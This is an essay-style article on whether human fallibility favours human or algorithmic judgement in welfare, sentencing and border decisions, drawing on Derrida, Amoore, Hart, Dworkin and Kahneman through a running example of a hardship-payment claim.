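# Human fallibility, undecidable decisions and the choice between human and algorithmic judgement

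## The question and the terms it turns on

Many courts, welfare offices, employers and border agencies now use algorithms, step-by-step procedures that a computer can carry out, to decide who goes to prison, receives benefits, gets a job or enters a country, or to advise the people who decide. This makes an old question about human fallibility, people's constant liability to make mistakes, more pressing. On one view, fallibility is a reason to use algorithms wherever they make better decisions. Defenders of human judgement reply that some decisions are undecidable, meaning that no rule, fact or calculation settles them. They argue that a person who has to judge such a case, perhaps badly, keeps open outcomes that a calculation would rule out. Their critics answer that someone whose claim is wrongly rejected gains nothing from having had a human reject it.

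### A claim of exceptional hardship

Imagine a woman who asks her local welfare office for a one-off payment. The payment is due to anyone in "exceptional hardship", a phrase no regulation defines. Her employer has halved her hours, she owes two months' rent, and she has spent her savings on moving her sick father into her flat. An official could read the file, talk to her and decide. Or the office could run the file through a model it trained on several thousand past claims. If the model gives her a score of 0.58 and the office pays only at 0.60 or above, she gets nothing.

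The score estimates how likely past officials would have been to grant a claim with features like hers, and it can use only features that the office recorded. If the database has no field for sick parents, the score cannot take her father into account. Somebody chose the threshold of 0.60. A higher threshold would refuse more people in real hardship, while a lower one would pay more people who are not. *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka's philosophical article on delegating grave decisions to AI, treats such thresholds as value choices. Its example is a bank that cares more about avoiding bad loans than about judging borrowers accurately, and so accepts excluding some reliable borrowers.

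A trained model of this kind is only one sort of algorithm. The office could instead use a written rule set, in which a person has set every condition, for instance "pay if rent arrears exceed eight weeks and savings are below £300". Or it could use a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, which could read the claimant's letter alongside the official guidance and draft a decision with reasons. The choice affects what the claimant can challenge. A rule set gives her the condition she failed to meet, a statistical model gives her a number, and a language model gives her fluent reasons that are not guaranteed to describe how it reached its answer. Susienka draws much the same division, between classical symbolic, predictive and generative AI, and directs her concerns mainly at the last two.

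Automation also comes in degrees. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses "automated decision-making" both for systems that produce a decision outright and for systems that produce information on which a person then decides. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi) discusses a case about the second kind, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). The defendant objected to the trial judge's use of a score that estimated the defendant's risk of reoffending from statistics about other people. The court rejected the objection and held that the score merely gave the judge "more complete information".

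In the welfare office, an official might see the 0.58, telephone the claimant and pay her anyway. Another might approve forty refusals an hour without opening a file. Both are humans in the loop, meaning people placed in an automated process to approve, correct or override its output, but only the first makes a decision. An algorithmic decision is therefore best understood as one determined by the output of a rule set, a statistical model or a language model, whether or not an official signs it. Legal definitions often differ. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions with legal or similar effects that are based *solely* on automated processing, so an official's involvement can change which protections a claimant has.

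### What "undecidable" means

Suppose now that the file is complete. The official has the bank statements, the landlord's letter and the doctor's report, and nobody disputes any of them. She may still be unable to determine from the regulations and the facts whether this hardship is exceptional. Careful colleagues would disagree, each citing earlier cases, and the office must answer by Friday. A decision like this is undecidable, meaning that someone must make it although no rule, fact or calculation settles it. The philosopher Jacques Derrida and the geographer Louise Amoore both based accounts of responsibility on this idea. Legal theorists would say that "exceptional" has an open texture, meaning that its application to unforeseen cases is unsettled. Whether any decision really is undecidable remains in dispute, since a sceptic can always say that a best answer exists and the official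 has failed to find it.

Missing information is a separate difficulty. An official can ask for a bank statement that the claimant forgot to enclose, or wait a month to learn whether her landlord will evict her. But someone who had witnessed every hour of the claimant's year would still have to judge whether her hardship was exceptional. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster came close to confusing the two difficulties in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991). He contrasted decidable questions, such as whether 3,396,714 is divisible by two, with questions that are undecidable in principle. He argued that the framework in which people ask a decidable question has already fixed its answer, and so "only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide". In his view, people are free to choose an answer when nothing compels one, and they are responsible for their choice. Yet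 his leading example of an undecidable question was the origin of the universe, on the ground that "nobody was there to watch it". A lack of witnesses makes evidence scarce, but it does not show that the question has no answer.

An office can also make an undecidable question decidable by fiat. If it defines exceptional hardship as eight weeks of arrears, a clerk can settle any claim in seconds, but whoever chose eight weeks has already made the judgement. *Undeciding the Decidable*, a later response to von Foerster, argues that taking responsibility for undecidable questions is not enough, because the frameworks that decided the other questions in advance can be unjust.

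Mathematicians use "undecidable" differently. They apply it to an infinite family of questions when no single method can answer all of them, even though each has a definite answer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether that statement is derivable in the logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry. Many textbooks also credit his paper with a proof about the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the paper never discusses halting, although Turing did prove a closely related result about whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Turing's theorem does not show that a computer cannot judge a hardship claim.

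### Error, bias and noise

Fallibility is a disposition to make errors, not the occurrence of one, so an official who decides every claim correctly this week is still fallible. A model is fallible in the same sense, since it too can refuse a claim that it should have granted. Some errors do not involve hard judgement, as when an official misreads a rent statement or a clerk types the claimant's income into the wrong field. Undecidability does not excuse these mistakes, because the correct figure is in the file.

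Errors across many decisions fall into two components. Bias is error that leans in one direction, for instance against one group, and noise is unwanted variation between decisions on like cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, interviewed by Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, gave the relation between them as an equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the office also sets the amount of each payment and the right sum for the claimant is £500. Four officials read copies of her file; two would award £300 and two £500. Their average is £400, so the bias is £100 in the office's favour. Each award is £100 from that average, so the noise, measured as a standard deviation, is also £100. The squared error is 40,000 for each £300 award and zero for each £500 award, so the mean squared error is 20,000, which equals the squared bias plus the squared noise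 (100² + 100²). A model that awarded £400 on every such file would remove the noise and halve the mean squared error, but it would underpay every claimant by £100.

An observer can sometimes recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer rejects a candidate because she is a woman, but noise shows only when decisions are compared. A claimant who meets a strict official on Tuesday has no way of knowing that a lenient one was on duty on Monday. To measure noise, Kahneman recommends a noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to several interchangeable staff and compares their answers. Nobody needs to know the correct answer. At one insurance company, executives had expected underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the difference was about 55 per cent. To reduce noise, Kahneman suggests that a rule or an algorithm might replace the human judge in fairly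 simple judgements, and that in complex ones, such as sentencing, people follow a more disciplined procedure before they reach an overall view.

Much of the later dispute is about the word "unwanted" in the definition. Kahneman's co-author Olivier Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that variation is a fault in professional judgements because they have a correct answer, so if two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one is wrong. A hardship claim may be different. If the facts and rules permit either answer, two officials can disagree without either being mistaken. Their disagreement may still be unwanted, because the same office has treated two people in the same position differently. Someone can therefore object to noise on grounds of equality without believing that every claim has a single right answer.

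Sunstein (2022) says in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms eliminate noise and could counteract cognitive biases, but warns that they can encode discrimination. His point about noise fits a fixed rule set or a fixed statistical model, which returns the same result for the same input. It fits language models less well because many generate text partly at random and can produce different answers to the same request.

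### Answering for a decision, checking it and disputing it

If the refusal was a mistake, the claimant's options depend on three properties of the process, which writers on automated decisions often treat together.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain and justify a decision and to bear the consequences. Cobbe and colleagues follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, for whom an actor owes an account to a forum that can question it and impose consequences. For the hardship claim, the actor might be the official, the head of the office or the company that built the model. The forum might be a tribunal, an auditor or an elected council, and each would need different information. A tribunal could learn from the claimant's score of 0.58 why the computer refused the claim, but an elected council would need to know why the office stops paying below 0.60.

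A decision process is reviewable if someone else can reconstruct and check how a decision came about. Cobbe and colleagues derive their version of reviewability from English administrative law, in which courts mainly ask whether the decision-maker followed a proper process and seldom whether the outcome was right. Courts ask, for example, whether she considered everything relevant and whether she left the whole decision to somebody else. Cobbe and colleagues call for records from the commissioning of a system to its use and later investigation. A reviewer of the hardship claim would want to know which past claims the model learned from, who set the threshold, whether the father's illness entered the calculation and what the official saw on her screen. A human decision can also fail this test. If an official refuses the claim after a conversation and keeps no notes, a reviewer has very little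 from which to reconstruct the decision.

A decision is contestable if the person it affects has a real chance to dispute it and have it changed. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Contributors disagreed about whether contestability matters in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability, but they agreed that it protects individuals. According to the submissions, the person affected has to know about the decision and her right to challenge it. She also needs an explanation good enough to show whether a challenge is worth making, and a way to get the decision reviewed. Many contributors wanted redress as well, such as a new decision or compensation.

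An office can have some of these properties without the others. It may log every calculation but offer no appeal, so an auditor can find a mistake that the claimant cannot get corrected. If it offers an appeal but keeps no records, the reviewer has little evidence beyond the claimant's word.

### Two readings of the question

People who ask whether human fallibility is a reason to prefer human judgement over algorithmic judgement, or the reverse, may be asking either of two questions.

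Some ask whether human fallibility is a reason to replace humans with machines. Solove and Matsumi describe two arguments that encourage people to think so. The "Awful Human Argument" is that people decide badly and machines can decide better, while the "Better Together Argument" recommends machines as aids that improve human decisions. Susienka reports a stronger idea, that people may have a responsibility to hand over some decisions because they are fallible. Solove and Matsumi are sceptical, and would point out that evidence that officials decide hardship claims badly doesn't show how well the model decides them. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, are more hopeful about machines, but they too ask public officials to consider case by case whether a human or a machine would work better.

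Others ask whether the openness of fallible judgement is a reason to keep human decision-makers. The discretion that allows an official to misjudge a claimant also allows the official to notice that the claimant's situation is unlike any in the earlier files. On this reading, the danger of a score is foreclosure, which means that the way a decision is made closes off other possible outcomes or claims.

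People who would replace humans with algorithms use "fallibility" to mean being prone to error, while those who would keep humans usually mean latitude, the freedom to decide either way. A tired, careless official is more prone to error than her colleagues but has no more latitude.

Arguments for human judgement often run four claims together:

1. Humans err.
2. Their errors are tolerable.
3. The latitude that permits error is valuable.
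4. Therefore humans should decide.

Everyone in the dispute accepts that humans err, and hardly anyone argues that their errors are tolerable under all conditions. Defenders of undecidability can regard a wrongful refusal as a serious wrong that calls for redress, and their case does not depend on excusing it. Their opponents argue that people have a claim to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. On this better-decision argument, an official's errors are tolerable only where no available alternative does better.

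The sharpest disagreement is about latitude. Defenders of undecidability value latitude because it leaves room for another outcome and for a later challenge. Those who make the better-decision argument value it where it leads to better decisions. In their view, a claimant who loses her rent money through an official's free choice has no reason to value that freedom.

Defenders of undecidability accept that humans should make undecidable decisions, but this does not commit them to a view on who should calculate a pension. Their opponents reject the general principle that humans should decide, but accept that humans should make any class of decisions they in fact make better than algorithms. Susienka reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She holds that in some high-stakes cases a person is owed a human decision, even if the machine would have given the same answer, because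 someone should bear the moral weight of it. Her argument does not depend on human errors being tolerable or on latitude being valuable.

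## The argument from undecidability

The argument that an official's latitude keeps other outcomes open is based mainly on the work of Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher known for deconstruction, a way of reading that exposes the unstated assumptions of a text or institution. In *Force of Law*, Derrida (1992) argued that no rule can guarantee a just decision. He wrote the essay for a 1989 conference at a New York law school, with judges rather than computers in mind. Louise Amoore, a political geographer who has interviewed the designers of border-control algorithms, later drew on the essay to explain what a society loses when it acts on a model's output.

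### Law and justice

Derrida distinguishes justice from law (*droit*). Law consists of general rules that a state can enforce, while justice concerns particular people in a particular situation. For example, the people who drafted the rules on hardship payments did not know about the woman who moved her sick father into her flat. An official who applies those rules correctly acts legally, but in Derrida's view this does not make the decision just. Kant similarly held that a person can conform to duty without acting out of duty.

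Derrida does not want officials to abandon the rules. People enforce law in the name of justice, and justice without enforceable law would have no effect, so each depends on the other although they never coincide. Because people made the law, other people can reinterpret and improve it, which he calls a stroke of luck for politics. But he argues that every legal order rests on a founding act that no earlier law authorised. The hardship office has a smaller version of the same problem. It can cite the regulation to explain why it refuses some claims, but no regulation required it to draw the line at 0.60.

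### Three difficulties in a just decision

Derrida calls the obstacles to a just decision aporias, from the Greek for a path with no way through. He describes three and regards them as versions of a single difficulty.

Derrida argues that a judge who ignored the law and improvised would not be just, but that a judge who lets the rule produce the whole result is "a calculating machine". A just judge has to follow the law and also suspend it long enough to ask whether it should govern this case, as if inventing it again. Derrida calls this "fresh judgment", a phrase he borrows from the literary theorist Stanley Fish. A fresh judgement may agree with every earlier one. An official who refuses a hardship payment on the usual ground has judged afresh if she first asked what the payment is for, but not if she refused because the office refused the last forty applications.

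Derrida calls another difficulty the ghost of the undecidable. The official does more than waver between two answers, because she has to decide and has to take the rules into account, yet the rules do not yield an answer. Derrida argues that anyone who has not gone through this "ordeal" has carried out a programme rather than made a free decision. The ordeal does not end when the official sends the letter refusing the claim. She can then restate her refusal as a rule, for instance that caring for a parent is not exceptional, and the rule seems to have produced the refusal. But nothing guaranteed that rule, so it remains possible that she should have paid.

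The remaining difficulty is urgency. The claimant's rent is due and the office must answer by Friday. With more time, the office might obtain a missing bank statement, but Derrida thinks that even an official with unlimited time and information would have to stop deliberating and act, and that the act never simply follows from the deliberation. He describes it as acting "in the night of non-knowledge and non-rule". He also distinguishes a future that reproduces the present from one that is still "to come", and places justice in the second because it depends on events that no calculation predicted.

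He denies that a programme can decide because we call an act just or unjust only if someone performed it freely and is responsible for it. If a procedure fixes the result, the person who runs it is not free with respect to that result. The result may be legal, and even correct, but nobody decided it in the sense that justice requires.

This is a demanding sense of "decision". A critic who makes the better-decision argument can accept Derrida's use of the word and still ask why the claimant should value decisions of this kind. To answer, a defender of undecidability has to show that the official's ordeal does claimants some good. The claim that human judgement keeps alternatives open is an attempt to show this.

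### From the mechanical judge to the automated court

Derrida used a calculating machine as a metaphor for a thoughtless judge. In *Nevermore Algorithmic Justice*, Krištofík (2024) applies the metaphor literally to a fully automated court, which did not exist when he wrote. In this court, a model trained on past judgments issues rulings without human involvement. He argues that the model cannot judge afresh because it finds only correlations in past rulings, not the reasons behind them. Those reasons may be unknowable anyway, since Derrida doubted that anyone could know what had moved a judge, or whether the judge had really decided at all. Krištofík adds that statistical methods pull towards the average, which disadvantages unusual cases. He concludes that an automated court would apply law without justice, and that the state's force would then be violence, because he holds that only justice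 makes it legitimate.

He overstates the point when he writes that "every judgment that will be carried out has already been carried out". A model regularly returns results for combinations of features that occurred in none of its training cases. But a fixed statistical model cannot begin to take account of a factor it has always left out, such as a sick parent, until someone adds the field and retrains it.

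Krištofík also limits his conclusion, because he thinks that automation suits easy, repetitive administrative decisions very well, such as those about public registries. Derrida makes no such exception. He says that each case is different and that any decision worthy of the name goes through the undecidable. Krištofík's position is easier to defend, because it is hard to believe that correcting a postcode is an ordeal for a clerk. But somebody must then sort the easy cases from the hard ones, and an office that defines exceptional hardship as eight weeks of arrears will count the claimant's case as easy.

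### Choice, government and new beginnings

Von Foerster and Derrida made parts of the same argument in different ways. Von Foerster separates undecidable questions from decidable ones and holds that only the undecidable ones are ours to decide, while Derrida finds something undecidable even where a rule seems to supply the answer. Von Foerster also recommends acting to increase the number of choices. *Undeciding the Decidable* objects that this advice is of limited help where people are in conflict, are unequal or need to act together. In a hardship office with a fixed budget, a payment that gives one claimant more choices leaves less money for the next, and the official cannot tell from the advice whose choices to increase.

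The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann built von Foerster's thesis into his theory of organisations. He argued that an organisation announcing a decision communicates both the option it chose and the fact that it had others, since otherwise nobody would recognise a decision. Yet the choice has just removed those other options. On his account, organisations were coping with this paradox long before they had computers. They point to rules, procedures and the rank of whoever signed, which hides the undecidability by making the choice look less arbitrary than it was.

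Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian legal philosopher, thinks that algorithms have nevertheless changed how institutions exercise power, and she calls the new form "algorithmic governmentality". Institutions find correlations in large amounts of data and act on what people will probably do, without having to address them as persons who can explain themselves. The hardship office can score a claimant without asking her anything. On Rouvroy's account, the claimant may not only get a wrong answer but also loses the chance to say who she is and what her records leave out.

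Hannah Arendt gives a reason to mind that loss. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she used the word "natality" for the human capacity to begin something new, and observed that new things always happen against the statistical odds. A claimant's score is based on what happened to people with similar records, so it leaves no room for an official to respond to her in a way no official has before. But Arendt was writing about political action among equals, and a claimant who depends on an official for her rent is not the official's equal. Arendt's idea alone does not show that new beginnings should happen in welfare offices.

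### Amoore on doubt and foreclosure

Amoore's version of the argument starts from how a neural network produces its output. A neural network is a model made of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Amoore explains in *Doubtful Algorithms* that engineers often train one on a "ground truth", a set of examples that people have labelled. If the hardship office used such a network, its ground truth might be several thousand old files marked "granted" or "refused". Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, until its outputs come close to those marks. A large network can have hundreds of millions of weights. When the claimant's file goes in, thousands of combinations of her rent, wages and savings raise or lower the result, which is a single number between 0 and 1.

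Amoore's central observation is that many unsettled choices lie behind that number. A designer of border-control software told her that he "plays with" his networks. He takes an experimental model to a team of border staff, compares its outputs with the ones they want, and adjusts the weights. A small adjustment can change the result for a traveller. Amoore also quotes advice from a handbook on anomaly detection that engineers should experiment with a model's sensitivity, because there is always a trade-off between catching everything unusual and raising more alarms than staff can handle. In the hardship office, other reasonable settings might have given the claimant 0.63, but the output of 0.58 does not show that those settings were possible.

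Amoore concludes that the output places the decision "beyond doubt". The office does not treat a score of 0.58 as a reason to hesitate, although it looks like an expression of doubt. It compares the score with 0.60 and refuses the claim. A mistake does not bring the doubt back either, because engineers treat it as a distance between the output and a target, which they can shorten by improving the model. If the claimant proves that her score was wrong, the engineers correct some weights, but the old files remain the standard of what hardship is. On Amoore's account, the claimant's success improves the model without reopening the question that matters to her.

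In *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore (2020) developed this into a theory of "double political foreclosure", and she restates the definition in *Machine learning political orders* (Amoore, 2022). One part is the condensation just described, in which many possibilities become a single output that "appears to resolve political duress". The other is pre-emption. The model sorts people by attributes it must be able to recognise in advance, which closes off political claims before anyone has made them.

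Pre-emption is easier to see outside the welfare office. In Woznicki and Amoore's *The politics of artificial intelligence*, a 2018 interview, Amoore gives the example of Baltimore in 2015, after the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man whom police had arrested. She says that algorithms "detected hints of unrest" in social media, and the authorities stopped high-school students from boarding buses to join the protest. The students were stopped before they could make their demand, so nobody had to consider or reject it. For the hardship claimant, the parallel would be a campaign to have care for a parent count as hardship, in an office whose database has no field for parents.

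Amoore also makes her most direct statement about human fallibility in the interview, where she grants that a judge, a border guard or a police officer may turn out to have been wrong. She says that acknowledging that they decide in the dark leaves space for "other pathways not taken". She objects to neural networks because institutions present their output as support for a decision when that output has supposedly already resolved the difficulty.

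### The argument in steps

Neither Derrida nor Amoore sets the argument out as a proof, but a defender of human judgement could combine their claims as follows:

1. Some decisions about people are undecidable.
2. A human official who faces such a decision can acknowledge that the rules and facts also allowed another outcome.
3. If the official acknowledges this, the rejected outcome remains a real alternative that the claimant, a reviewer or a later official can take up.
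4. A model condenses the alternatives into one output, and the institution acts on that output as if it settled the matter.
5. A model registers a claim only through features that its data already contain, so it cannot register a new kind of claim.
6. Therefore, in undecidable cases, human judgement keeps alternative futures open, while an algorithmic decision forecloses them.

The hardship official reads the file and hears about the claimant's father. She refuses the claim but notes that caring for a parent might count as exceptional and that she found the case close. A colleague who reads the note next month can decide the other way, and the claimant's adviser can quote it on appeal. If the model refuses the claim, the file shows a score of 0.58 and does not mention the father.

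H. L. A. Hart's work on the open texture of rules and Mireille Hildebrandt's on law and computation provide more modest grounds for Step 1 than Derrida does, so it does not depend on him. Someone who thinks that a best answer always exists will reject Step 1. A defender can reply that an answer cannot settle a decision if nobody can identify it before the decision is due. This reply weakens the argument, though, because it makes the difficulty look like ignorance, which a better method of finding answers might remove.

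### What stays open after a refusal

An obvious objection to step 3 is that a human decision excludes alternatives too. Derrida himself says that a decision cuts. That the official could have paid does not help the claimant. She does not get her money, and if her landlord evicts her in the meantime, a more generous reading of the rules next year will not give her back the flat.

The best reply is that the claim and the meaning of the rule remain open, although the payment cannot. One official's refusal does not bind the next, who may read "exceptional hardship" differently. The claimant can also argue on appeal that the first official gave too little weight to her father's illness, because that official considered and decided how much weight it deserved.

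Both kinds of openness depend on arrangements outside the official's mind: a record of her reasons, someone with the power to change the result, and enough independence for colleagues to disagree. If she agonises over the file and then sends a form letter, nobody else can examine or challenge her reasoning. In that case an algorithm's score may even be more useful to the claimant, who can see that the claim missed the threshold by 0.02 and have a lawyer ask why the threshold was not 0.55.

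Amoore could reply that the score of 0.02 measures only how closely the file resembles files that officials once granted. It does not measure doubt about whether caring for a parent is exceptional, because that question never came up. The claimant can challenge the threshold or the missing field, but then she is arguing about the model's design rather than her hardship.

That reply works against an office that treats the score as final. It is weaker where an appeal body can set the score aside and consider her hardship afresh, and institutions sometimes abandon an algorithm altogether. In Dwyer and O'Grady's review forum on *Cloud Ethics*, Dwyer mentions the United Kingdom's 2020 school examination results, which were determined by an algorithm and which the authorities eventually dropped, at least for some pupils. Whether human or algorithmic decisions are easier to reopen is therefore partly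 a question of fact, which philosophical argument alone cannot settle.

### Mercy and cruelty

An official who is free to pay someone the rules would probably exclude is also free to refuse someone they would probably include. If nothing settles the claim, an official who dislikes the claimant's manner can find her hardship ordinary. The eight-week rule protects a claimant who is clearly nine weeks in arrears because it prevents officials from refusing her. Rights often protect people by limiting what officials can do, and the people who hold them have good reason to want those limits.

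Derrida warned that the idea of incalculable justice, "left to itself", lies close to the worst, because people can put it to the most perverse uses. He therefore thought that justice requires officials to calculate, taking law and rules as far as they will go. An official who refuses out of spite has let a consideration that the rules exclude decide the case, and so has not faced the undecidable in Derrida's sense. An official who thinks the refusal too obvious to need thought has not faced it either.

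This deals with spite but not with severity. A conscientious official may study the rules, feel the difficulty, and then refuse the claimant because she believes that adult children should expect to look after their parents. She has gone through the ordeal as fully as a generous colleague would. Officials can learn something from Derrida's account about how to decide, but it gives the claimant no assurance about the result.

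Defenders can still point out that the rights that now protect people from officials began as claims that the law of the time did not recognise. Derrida cites the abolition of slavery and the Declaration of the Rights of Man, and says that each such advance makes people reconsider the foundations of the law they had. Amoore writes about future claims to rights that nobody has yet registered. A society that ruled out every unforeseen claim would keep its present protections but gain no new ones. This is a good reason to leave some way for new claims to arise, but a weaker reason to give each official wide discretion over each payment. New claims can also arise through legislation, litigation and protest, which do not make one claimant's rent depend on one official's views about family duty.

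### Judgement moved elsewhere

Step 4 assumes that the model's output replaces human judgement. Amoore's fieldwork suggests that the judgement has moved. People chose the old files, decided what to record about each claimant, and set the threshold. In the interview she recalls desk analysts and police operators saying that they can move the threshold if the output is no use to them. Derrida writes that "the decision to calculate is not of the order of the calculable". An office that adopts a model has made an undecidable decision in adopting it, and another in setting the threshold at 0.60. On this objection, the choice between human and algorithmic judgement is a choice between an official's judgement about one case and designers' judgement about thousands.

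The best reply accepts that the decision has moved elsewhere but denies that the move is harmless. The designer who sets the threshold decides before the claimant has applied and never hears about her father. The designer therefore cannot respond to her as a particular person, which Derrida says justice requires. Amoore adds that no identifiable person makes the decision, because it comes from engineers, border officers, old data and the training process. Each person involved can shift responsibility to the rest.

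Still, the reply does not prove enough to defend human judgement. Parliaments and ministries have always made general choices about people they will never meet, and the author of an eight-week rule is as far from the claimant as the designer of a model. When a general choice is made openly, claimants can organise against it together, which they can hardly do against forty private judgements by forty officials. The objection therefore refutes the claim that algorithms abolish undecidable choices, but beyond that it is only a complaint about where those choices now happen and about the habit of presenting them as technical adjustments.

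Step 5 needs a similar correction. A statistical model with no field for sick parents cannot take them into account. A language model that reads the claimant's letter can at least use the sentence about her father, and it can draft an argument that care is a form of hardship even if no official has accepted one. Krištofík would answer that the model still draws on what people wrote in the past, but officials also draw on the past when they learn from precedent and from each other. The remaining difference is that an official with authority can change the office's practice by accepting the argument in a decision, whereas the model's draft changes nothing until someone with authority adopts it. That difference comes from how the office distributes power, which it could change.

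### Doubt in people and machines

Amoore herself poses the most serious problem for the argument, because she rejects the contrast between open humans and closed algorithms. *Cloud Ethics*, according to its publisher's summary, finds partiality and opacity in both human and algorithmic decisions. In Dwyer and O'Grady's forum, she writes that the failure to give a full account of one's actions is a problem "common to humans and to algorithms". She calls the human in the loop "an impossible figure", since nobody who sees only the final score can engage with the doubts inside the model. A person who receives a facial-recognition match, for example, does not see the weights and thresholds that produced it. In *Doubtful Algorithms*, she says that her proposal is not a call to put the human back in the loop.

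Her main example of lost doubt is a human decision, the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the seals for its booster rockets had warned NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The temperature at launch was 28 degrees. NASA's managers had noted that hot gas had leaked past the seals on warmer days too, so they treated the evidence about temperature as incomplete and left it out of their decision. Twenty-four earlier flights without a lost mission seemed to show that flying was safe.

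The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission of inquiry, later asked the engineers to write down their own estimates of the risk of failure. According to Amoore, those who worked on the seals put it at about 1 in 25 and those who worked on the shuttle's engines at 1 in 200. NASA's official figure was 1 in 100,000. A computer model had supported the decision to launch, but managers made that decision, and they removed the engineers' doubts from it as thoroughly as any network could. Step 2 is only the claim that a human official *can* acknowledge the alternative, and these managers could have done so but did not.

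A defender can answer that the managers failed to do something they were capable of, which is why we can blame them. But if acknowledgement is what keeps alternatives open, the argument supports acknowledgement, not human beings as such. Amoore draws roughly this conclusion. She asks which pathways a network did not take to its output, and whether its weights could be made to bear the burden of political undecidability. An office could partly follow her by reporting how the score changes under other reasonable settings, or by not treating any score near the threshold as a refusal. Such an office might keep more alternatives open than one where an official approves forty refusals an hour.

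Amoore's reviewers are sceptical that doubt can achieve so much. The geographer Emily Gilbert points out that armed forces know their algorithms are partial and complex, and invest in them partly for that reason. She also asks whether attention to an algorithm's opacity distracts from holding anyone to account for its effects. O'Grady observes that people live with doubt in different ways, and cites a nun in John Patrick Shanley's play *Doubt* who turns doubts about her own vocation into suspicion of others. An official might likewise turn self-doubt into suspicion of a claimant. Amoore replies to Gilbert that asking for partial accounts gives people more places to challenge a system, and that naming a single culprit can let the underlying practice spread. In this reply she gives a reason to look in more places, but does not explain what a challenger should do on finding doubt there or why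 finding it would make an institution yield.

Anyone arguing from Amoore's position to a preference for human deciders has to add the premise that only a person can acknowledge an alternative in the way that matters. The premise would rest on the claim that only a person can have been free to choose the alternative and can be asked afterwards why they did not. Derrida's account of responsibility points towards this premise, and Susienka's claim that someone should bear the moral weight of a grave decision would support it. Amoore would resist it, since she regards the deciding subject as already a composite of people and machines. Without the premise, the argument from undecidability counts against any process, human or automated, that presents an open question as closed.

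## Open rules, hard choices and uncertainty about values

The argument from undecidability fails at its first step if every decision about a person has a right answer. An official who refused a hardship claim would then be correct or mistaken, as in arithmetic, and people would only need to ask whether humans or algorithms are right more often. Derrida's reasons for thinking otherwise depend on his view of justice. Legal philosophers have debated the same question on narrower grounds since the 1950s, mostly in relation to judges.

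### The park and the superhuman judge

H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher who wrote *The Concept of Law* (1961), imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes a family car, but it is much less clear whether it excludes a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart used this example to explain open texture, the idea that general words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of cases in which competent speakers can disagree.

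Hart thought better drafting would not remove the fringe of unclear cases, because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances and their aims are partly unformed as a result. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park. They never considered how much quiet they would give up to let a child drive a toy car, so nobody can find the answer by studying their intentions. When the toy car arrives, an official has to weigh the peace of the park against the child's pleasure, and her choice makes the rule more definite.

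"Exceptional hardship" works the same way. A family whose house has burned down falls within the core, while the woman who moved her sick father into her flat is in the fringe. Hart thought that officials have a real choice only in the fringe, so his claim is narrower than Derrida's. But it can be hard to tell where the core ends. Hart's American critic Lon Fuller imagined veterans who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but an official has to ask what the ban is for before deciding whether it applies. If Fuller was right, even recognising a clear case takes judgement.

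Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, argued that the law still binds judges when no rule settles a case. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather and then claimed an inheritance under his will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused the claim on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin held that such principles are as much a part of the law as statutes are, and that judges should look for the principles that best fit and justify past decisions. In *Hard Cases* (1975) he imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman learning and patience, who could do this for an entire legal system. Ordinary judges cannot, but Dworkin held that even in a hard case one party usually has a right to win before the judge rules.

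Dworkin had two main reasons for thinking that hard cases usually have a right answer. Lawyers who disagree about a hard case argue as if one side were correct, which would be odd if the law did not settle the case. And if a judge made new law, the loser would be held to a rule that did not exist when he acted. Critics answer that the way lawyers argue shows only that they assume there is a right answer, and that two sets of principles might fit and justify past decisions equally well. Dworkin accepted that ties were possible but expected them to be rare in a developed legal system.

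Others have been much more sceptical than Hart. William Lucy, in *Understanding and Explaining Adjudication* (1999), contrasts orthodox writers, who think legal materials can guide and justify a judge's decision, with "heretics", who think they are too indeterminate or contradictory to do so. Hart and Dworkin are close by that measure, because both think most cases have an answer, though they differ over the rest.

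If Hart is right, one official may pay the hardship claimant and another refuse her without either misapplying the regulation, whereas if Dworkin is right, one of them has decided wrongly. Dworkin's position therefore seems to help the better-decision argument, since it implies that there is a correct answer which one decider could reach more often than another. But he also held that an answer can be right even if nobody can prove it. An office that wanted to test whether a model decides hard claims more accurately than officials do would need a set of hard claims with the correct answers marked. The only set it has was marked by officials, so it cannot check either the model or the officials against the right answers Dworkin had in mind.

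### Words that people can dispute

Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, treats the ambiguity of legal language as a protection. A written norm can be read in several ways, so the person it affects can dispute an authority's reading, and the authority then has to give reasons. An independent court has the last word because the dispute must end. Hildebrandt regards both the ability to dispute a reading and the court's power to settle the dispute as central to the rule of law.

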